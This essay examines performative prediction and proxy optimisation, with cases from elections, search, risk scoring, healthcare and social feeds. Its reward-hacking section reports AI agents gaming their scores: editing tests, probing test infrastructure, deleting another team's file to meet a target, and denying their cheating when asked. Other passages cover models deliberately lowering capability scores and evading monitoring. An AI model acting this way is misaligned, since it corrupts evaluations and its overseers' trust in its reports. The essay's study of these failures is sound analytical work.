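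Squared error is strictly proper, but this guarantees honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Other strictly proper losses have the same weakness. Under the log loss, a forecast of 0 is too risky, but a forecast of about 0.17 lowers the candidate's actual chance to about 0.30 and has an expected loss of 0.665, compared with 0.693 for the honest forecast of 0.5.

Weaker influence can also distort forecasts. If an event's probability is $p = 0.16 + 0.2f$, where $f$ is the forecast, the honest forecast is 0.2. But forecasting 0.1 gives the lowest expected squared error, even though the event then happens 18% of the time.

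In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that, under mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a forecast short of certainty is almost never both honest and best-scoring. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10, although these were toy worlds in which outcomes responded linearly to forecasts.

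Designing a better score helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But under these scores, a mistake near one probability might cost the forecaster millions of dollars and the same mistake near another only a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

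### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Suppose a firm is using model $\phi$ and considers replacing it with $\theta$. Then

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

A forecaster can reduce its error by learning, which means fitting current conditions better, or by steering, which means changing conditions so that the model fits them. Suppose the election forecaster currently gives the candidate a 0.5 chance of winning and considers announcing 0 instead. On current data, where the candidate wins half the time, a forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of 0.50, twice the present 0.25. Once voters react to the new forecast, the error falls by 0.30, to 0.20. All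 of the improvement comes from steering, because the new forecast fits current conditions worse than the old one.

Whether a developer finds this improvement depends on the training method. In repeated retraining, developers fit a model to current data, deploy it, collect new data and fit it again, treating the data as given in each round. In the election, each new forecast equals the candidate's chance of winning under the previous forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0 therefore moves to 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, approaching the honest forecast of 0.5. Each step shrinks the gap to 60% of its previous size.

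Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model if $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. In the election, $\epsilon$ is 0.6 and both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are 2, so the condition holds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that, in practice, people are subject to an outdated model between rounds of retraining.

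Retraining avoids a deliberate search for influence, but the result can still be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers withdrawing their money if the forecast is high. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Under their formula, retraining moves a forecast that starts below 60% to 10%, and one that starts above 60% to 90%. Both final forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.09, but at 90% the bank probably collapses.

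Developers create an incentive to steer outcomes when they compare models by their results after deployment. Suppose the election forecaster tries 0.4 instead of 0.5 over many similar elections. The average error falls from 0.250 to 0.248. At 0.3 it falls to 0.242, and a forecaster who keeps whatever scores better will end up at 0. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if it rewards forecasts for being accurate after people have reacted to them. Nobody has to intend the influence, because selecting for better scores also selects for it.

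The more a model changes the world, the less its developers can learn about the world from their data. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model can perform on new people when its predictions affect the people it learns from, the people it is later used on, or both. In the worst case, an app's existing users make its predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the developers' data but fails in the wider population.

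### How much can a platform steer?

A small traffic app with a few hundred users cannot move a city's traffic, but one with millions can. Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of this ability in 2022, called performative power:

$$P = \max_{a \in A}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(b_i,\, b_i^{a})\,]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, $A$ the set of changes the platform could make, $b_i$ what user $i$ does now, $b_i^{a}$ what the user would do after change $a$, and $d$ the difference between the two. Performative power, $P$, is the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause. Under certain conditions, the amount a firm can gain by steering users is at most a constant times $P$, so a firm with no performative power cannot gain by steering and can only learn. In a simplified model of competition, two firms offering identical services are enough to reduce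 performative power to zero.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower limit on this power for online search. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the page appeared, adding a delay of about 40 milliseconds. Over five months, 85 volunteers used it in their ordinary searches and made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

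The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. Swapping it with the third result cut its share by 27 percentage points. Adverts and shopping boxes added to the loss. In searches where Google normally displayed a shopping box, the top result received 66% fewer clicks when it was one place lower and the page had adverts and boxes than when it was in its usual place and the page had neither. This figure is based on far less data, because such searches made up only 3.2% of events.

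Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. The tested rankings were therefore close to stable, and the clicks would appear to confirm almost any order used by a search engine that learned only from them. Google's order also seemed to reflect relevance, since its first result drew more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension moved them there.

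The researchers approached the volunteers personally, so the sample may not represent searchers in general. But the European Commission had found an effect of similar size in Britain when a result moved down two places. That finding came from its case against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues sketch how an investigator might use their results in such a case. If 80% of a rival site's search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and demotion costs it at least 0.8 × 66% of their clicks, Google can influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. The first two percentages are assumptions, although the Commission found that Google supplied up to 82% of visits to comparison sites in 2012.

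### When is a prediction enough to act on?

Predictions about people often change outcomes through the decisions that others base on them. A court that sets a higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* contrasts predictions of long unemployment, which can be self-fulfilling, with predictions of low risk from pneumonia, which can be self-defeating because they mislead the staff who decide which patients to treat first. Self-defeating predictions are easy to miss in historical data. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. The prediction was accurate only as long as doctors kept doing so and didn't act on it.

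*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses two examples to explain when a prediction is enough to make a decision. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because umbrellas keep people dry and do not affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it. The hospital's decision to call back patients after an X-ray was like the first case, because the callback could not change whether the patient already had pneumonia, and the hospital had stated in advance how bad each outcome would be.

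For the second kind of decision, let $Y(1)$ be the outcome if an institution acts and $Y(0)$ the outcome if it does not. The average effect of acting on people with features $x$ is

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

A risk model estimates only $Y(0)$, the outcome without help, or a mixture of the outcomes with and without help if the historical data include people who received it. Suppose a university can advise 100 students and has perfect forecasts of how many in each group would drop out without advice.

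| Group | Drop out without advice | Drop out with advice | Dropouts prevented per 100 advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 15% | 15 |

Choosing the students at highest risk means advising group A, which prevents two dropouts instead of 15. Perhaps many of the students in group A have already decided to move to another city.

A US scheme required people to use employment services if a model predicted that they would claim unemployment benefits for a long time. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a 2003 study of a model that predicted the length of claims better than earlier models, but the predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

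Estimating $\tau(x)$ is harder than estimating risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. Researchers need a randomised trial, or historical data in which similar people received different treatment for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared. A risk model can still be the right tool in two situations. The first is when an action helps nearly everyone who needs it, as large cash payments to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles may do, so the institution only has to find those people. The second is when an institution decides to help the worst-off first, even if others would benefit more. Liu, Raji and colleagues want institutions to make that moral choice openly.

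### Dropout warnings and advice

Results from education show why the effect of acting on a prediction matters. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-guided advising programme called MAAPS raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts which school pupils are at risk of dropping out, suggested that it had little or no effect on their success.

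The comparison is suggestive at best, because one programme served university students and the other schoolchildren, and only the first had a randomised trial. That trial tested the whole advising programme, so its result cannot be credited to the predictions alone. Still, a warning can help a pupil only if somebody at the school responds effectively.

A successful warning system also looks inaccurate. If the university advised everyone in group B, its forecast of 30% would be twice the actual dropout rate. An institution that judged its warning system only by accuracy would therefore prefer one that nobody acted on. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how researchers tested predictions in Wisconsin for the self-negating effect that an effective system should produce.

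In simulations, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gave models the prediction as an input, so that they could learn how predictions affected outcomes. This could greatly improve accuracy, but a model that maximises accuracy may still recommend too much or too little care. The same model led to very different outcomes when the researchers changed the rule for using it, aiming for a particular result rather than accuracy.

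In lending, the extra accuracy might come from harm to borrowers. Suppose a bank counts wrongly refused and wrongly granted loans as equally bad. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the bank expects 0.5 errors whether it lends or refuses. If an unaffordable loan then ruins the applicant's finances and the chance falls to 10%, the bank can refuse the next application and expect only 0.1 errors. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that a lender judged by accuracy can gain in this way when its applicants become less able to repay. They also find cases where both sides gain. A fairer policy can reduce the bank's losses over time if lending to a disadvantaged group leaves its members in a state where the bank expects smaller losses than if it had refused them.

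### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimisation as a category. They define it as using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Examples include tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. Such systems seem to spare officials the argument over what a fair rule would be, since the most accurate rule counts as the best.

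Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones in detail. They looked for seven flaws in each:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The data record a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Individual lives are hard to predict.
- Error rates differ between social groups.
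- People have no effective way to challenge a decision.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

One study found that COMPAS, a tool for assessing defendants, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137 available. Epic, a health technology company, advertised a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool, but an outside study measured 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

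Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems are illegitimate by default. They think the public accepted them because they were promised to be accurate, fair and efficient, so a system that falls short of those promises has lost its justification. Developers should therefore have to answer each objection before deployment, rather than campaigners having to prove harm afterwards. Wang and colleagues allow exceptions, and they require less of a travel agency choosing whom to send adverts than of a court.

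They report some support for all 56 combinations of system and flaw, but for more than half of them the evidence is partial or circumstantial, sometimes because companies disclose so little. Some of the flaws also occur outside prediction. Judges and recruiters rely on imperfect proxies too, and people try to impress them.

The main reply is that a flawed model may still be better than the human judgement it replaces. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and accept that a system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse. The COMPAS finding undermines the developer's claim to special accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that unaided people would predict better.

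Besides human discretion, public bodies can use simple published rules, which people find easier to check and challenge. Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance of a scarce place. Where predictions barely distinguish the candidates, a lottery loses little accuracy and makes the role of luck explicit.

Choosing between these options requires evidence about how each affects people's lives, and comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced rarely provides it. New Jersey began using an algorithmic risk assessment in decisions about pretrial release in 2017, and fewer defendants have been detained since. But Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that often accompany them. Trials also have to include the officials who use the model.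 In one large pilot, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme likely to help each jobseeker most. The tool estimated the effect of assigning each programme, as the theory advises, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

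## What goes wrong when a measurable stand-in is optimised hard?

Courts have no complete record of crimes, so the models they use predict arrests instead. Arrests are a proxy, meaning a measurable substitute, and optimising a proxy can weaken the connection that made it useful. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How badly a measure fails depends on why it differs from what people want.

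### Selecting for error

Suppose a firm has 1,000 candidate programs and a test that scores each one. A program's score $P$ is its true value $V$ plus an error $E$. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The expected value of a program with score $p$ is

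$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P = p] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; p = \frac{p}{2}$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of value and error. The winner is therefore worth only about 2.3, and the rest of its score is luck.

| Number of programs | Top score | True value of the top scorer | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
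| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider search makes the winning score more misleading, but it also finds better programs. The firm should still choose the program with the highest score, but expect it to perform somewhat below that score.

That advice fails if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A test might be roughly right about most programs but have bugs that give a few of them hundreds of extra points. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution where the probability of an error near size $e$ falls only as $1/e^2$. A very high score is almost as likely to come from a mediocre program as from a good one, and the expected value of a program with a high score $p$ is only about $2/p$. A program that scores 20 has an expected value of about 0.1. Among 1,000 programs, the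 median top score is about 460, and a program with that score has an expected value of about 0.004, hardly better than one picked at random.

If instead true values have heavy tails and the errors are normal, a very high score nearly always belongs to a very good program, so the firm loses little by picking the top scorer.

### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, because it omits something people value. Suppose a clinic has 10 hours of staff time a day and spends $x$ hours on appointments and $y$ on follow-up calls. Patients' total benefit is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. Managers count only the appointments, so the clinic's score is $\sqrt{x}$.

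| Stage | Appointments | Follow-up | Idle | Score | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| After using the idle time | 8 hours | 2 hours | 0 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| After cutting follow-up | 10 hours | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

While the clinic has idle time, raising the score helps patients, and anyone checking would find the score and patients' health rising together. Once the idle time is used up, the clinic can raise its score only by taking time from follow-up. The last 12% gain in the score lowers the benefit to patients by a quarter. An even split of the 10 hours would be best for patients, with a benefit of 4.47, but would score only 2.24.

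*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) draws a similar lesson from James Scott's history of German forestry. In the eighteenth century, foresters began planting timber trees at exact intervals and clearing the undergrowth, which made the wood easier to measure and more profitable. Production rose, and other countries copied the method for a century. But the soil deteriorated without the undergrowth and leaf litter, and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease.

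Schmer-Galunder concludes that optimising a complex system for a narrow metric destroys the conditions that sustain it. This is too strong as a general rule, since the clinic's narrow score did no harm until the idle time ran out. In the forest, though, timber itself depended on what the foresters had left out of their measure, so output eventually suffered too, and the damage took several generations to become visible.

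### Solutions at the edge of the rules

The clinic's managers could require at least two hours of follow-up a day. A scheduler maximising appointments would then provide exactly two. LaCroix and Bengio argue that explicit constraints generally push an optimiser to the limit of what they allow.

They start from the theorem that a bounded linear problem in standard form has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. Suppose a firm makes $x$ tonnes of a polluting product and $y$ tonnes of a clean one, for a profit of $3x + 2y$. The law limits $x$ to 4, and the firm has enough workers for 6 tonnes in total. From any point inside these limits, the firm can earn more by expanding production until it reaches a limit, then moving along that limit to a corner. The corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 2) bring profits of 0, 12, 12 and 16, so the firm should make 4 tonnes of the polluting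 product, the legal maximum. If the law allowed 5 tonnes, the best profit would be 17, so the firm has a reason to lobby for a looser law.

If profit from one product followed the curve $10 - (x-2)^2$, the firm would earn the most at 2 tonnes, and a legal limit of 4 would have no effect. LaCroix and Bengio accept that the theorem does not cover such cases, but reply that people often solve harder problems by turning them into linear or convex ones. (In a convex minimisation problem, any local minimum is also the lowest point overall.) Their reply works only for linear problems, because the firm's problem with the curved profit is also convex, and its best solution is well inside the limit.

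Their comparison with real companies has a similar gap, because a company that would gain from a law's repeal need not be operating at the legal limit. Suppose a company can earn 10 from a workshop making 2 tonnes or 20 from a factory making 9, and would lose money at any scale in between. If the law sets a limit of 5 tonnes, the company runs the workshop, well below the limit, and would still gain from repeal. Their inference is safe only when profit has a single peak. Corporate lobbying, which they treat as strong evidence that companies operate at the limit, shows only that a law is costly to those companies.

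Edge solutions occur often enough to matter, and they leave no margin for mistakes in the rules. LaCroix and Bengio warn that, with no such margin, small flaws in a law's wording can lead to harmful actions by companies or AI systems. They also doubt that more rules would solve the problem. The number of explicit linear rules needed to express a deep neural network can grow exponentially with its number of layers. They suspect that a principle like "do no harm" is just as hard to write out as rules, so they prefer principles that people interpret.

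Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare reward functions to incomplete contracts. An employer cannot list everything an employee should do in every situation, so any contract has gaps, which law and custom help to fill. A reward function has gaps for the same reason, but an AI system may lack the shared customs that help an employee work out what the employer would have wanted.

### Predicting cost instead of need

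In a well-known case from American healthcare, an omission caused damage even though the optimisation itself worked well. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year, because sicker people usually cost more and insurers record costs in detail. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

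*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores a cost-predicting algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

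They then trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second label is also a proxy, since a hospital can count only diagnosed illnesses, but it is much closer to need than cost is.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients given the same score, by 84%. New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department prohibited healthcare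 providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through decision-support tools.

### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies want people to value what they see, but clicks, replies and shares are much easier to measure. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what this proxy selects. In February 2023 they collected tweets from the engagement-ranked timelines of several hundred American Twitter users, and the most recent tweets from the accounts those users followed. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which.

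In the engagement-ranked timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to a political out-group, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the ranked political tweets, which made them feel worse about the out-group. Engagement was therefore a fair guide to what users wanted in general, but a poor one where anger drew replies.

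Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by how much each user said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it tended to favour tweets that agreed with the user's politics. Users' stated preferences are another proxy, and they omit any value in hearing from opponents.

Chronological order has drawbacks too. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political polarisation did not change measurably.

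A more targeted signal had a clearer effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes. After ten days, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who had seen more felt about 2 points colder. The experiment measured one harm that engagement ranking leaves out, and a platform that optimised this signal alone would have no reason to show people anything they cared about.

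### Reward hacking in current models

Twitter's algorithm scored well without breaking any rules. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, can also score well by interfering with the scoring, for example by editing the tests its code must pass. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking is hard to measure because the people or models looking for it can make mistakes. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

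In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
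|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the leading models is uncertain. But errors of that size cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

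Its definition of cheating is broad enough to include cases where no grader is deceived. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Like the clinic that cut follow-up, the agent met its target by damaging something the instruction left out.

### Training or optimisation?

Developers build all of these models by optimisation, usually next-word prediction followed by reinforcement learning on graded tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% shows that optimisation does not inevitably produce heavy cheating. A simple calculation shows how the same method can produce such different rates.

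Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass with probability $h$. Cheating always passes unless the grader notices, which happens with probability $d$. A pass earns 1, an honest failure 0 and a detected cheat $-L$. The expected reward for cheating is $(1-d) - dL$, so honest work earns more when

$$d > \frac{1-h}{1+L}$$

If honest attempts pass 40% of the time and a detected cheat scores 0, the grader has to catch more than 60% of cheats for honest attempts to score higher on average than cheating. If a detected cheat scores −1, the threshold falls to 30%. On a harder task, where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the two thresholds rise to 95% and 47.5%. Two developers with the same learning algorithm could therefore push their models in opposite directions, one towards honest attempts and the other towards cheating, because one has a better grader or sets easier tasks.

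The model's habits before this training also matter. Let $q$ be the probability that the model cheats, and suppose a single parameter $z$ sets the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The slope of the expected reward is then

$$\frac{dR}{dz} = q(1-q)\,(r_{\text{cheat}} - r_{\text{honest}})$$

where $r_{\text{cheat}}$ and $r_{\text{honest}}$ are the expected rewards for cheating and for honest work. When the model cheats half the time, $q(1-q)$ is 0.25. When it cheats once in 1,000 attempts, it is about 0.001, so the push towards cheating is 250 times weaker. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already tries.

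Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Gray Swan's table cannot be used for this, because the models also differ in size, age, ability and training data. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that a developer's general approach does not determine the rate on its own. A low rate might also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

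A model's rate of cheating can also change without retraining, depending on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The effect persisted on new problems with no record of earlier work, where 70% of agents who had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record.

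Instructions can also lower the rate of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked each of the 1,518 attempts. Detailed prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under such instructions, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. The prohibitions ruled out some methods but still left agents with a reason to find others.

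Cheating also distorts the scores developers use to compare models. Without the extra instructions, Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and some models' scores were up to five times too high. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on similar tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit it when asked.

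These results support a limited version of the worry about optimisation. A search tends to exploit a flawed grader when cheating raises the score and the system tries it. But developers can change both conditions, and cheating rates as different as 0.8% and 62.8% suggest that their choices matter a great deal. A high rate doesn't establish that reward is the model's goal, since habit or a misread instruction could produce the same behaviour.

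### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue over a proxy for the capability of whole models. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, $e^{L}$, measured after next-word training and before reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on unpublished internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. In natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The later model's average uncertainty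 about the next token is roughly that of a choice between 2.1 equally likely tokens.

Loss has advantages as a measure. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that it has remained a useful guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss can also reveal changes in pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

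But using loss as a limit reverses the incentive. To get a low loss on unseen text, a developer's model has to predict the text well. If the developer instead has to keep the loss above a certain level, it can make the model predict some text badly while keeping the abilities it wants. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to text that does occur.

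A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of $10^{-20}$. Each adds about 46 to the total loss, so the average loss per token rises by 0.046. That would hide about two years of progress at OpenAI's earlier pace, or three and a half months at the recent one. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks like this. They worry more about doubtful cases, such as a company that changes how it divides text into tokens or trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

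Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that developers can shift the number through their training set-up or the format of the evaluation, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Another is that loss doesn't register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

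| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

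Kaplan's third objection to a limit meant to buy time for safety is that companies unable to improve next-word prediction would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. The evidence on reward hacking gives this concern some support. Proxies are easiest to exploit in reinforcement learning, where a flawed grader can reward cheating directly.

How much progress would escape the limit is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace. But the estimate comes from a period without a limit, and companies forced to redirect their effort might improve faster by other routes. OpenAI's history also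 suggests that much progress could escape the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but still favour a limit, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it. They think an incomplete limit would slow development somewhat, and that developers could add restrictions on later training once a standard existed. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it.

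Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the figures directly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set. Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would verify them. This would close the gap that let o3 through, but a model can easily lower its capability score on purpose by giving wrong answers.

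## Does the training criterion tell you what the trained system pursues?

Developers can learn from the training criterion which behaviour the search favoured, but researchers disagree about how much more they can conclude from it. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for passing tests. The finished agent might aim to pass tests, to write programs that work or to satisfy its grader, or it might have habits and no aim. Any of these could produce the same high score in training. The difference shows when the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, for instance when a test contains a mistake and only a faulty program can pass it.

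### Reading the aim from the formula

Powell's *If You Want to Know What AI Does* (2024) gives the simplest answer, which is to look at the objective function. Powell, a specialist in optimisation who taught at Princeton for 39 years, starts with the problem of finding the function whose outputs best match a set of recorded answers. Nothing in that problem refers to money, time or lives. Powell concludes that a neural network is "unable to pursue any objective other than matching the training dataset".

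On this view, decision systems are different because an analyst has to specify their objective by choosing $C$, the function that scores each decision. The system can therefore pursue profit, short queues or lives saved.

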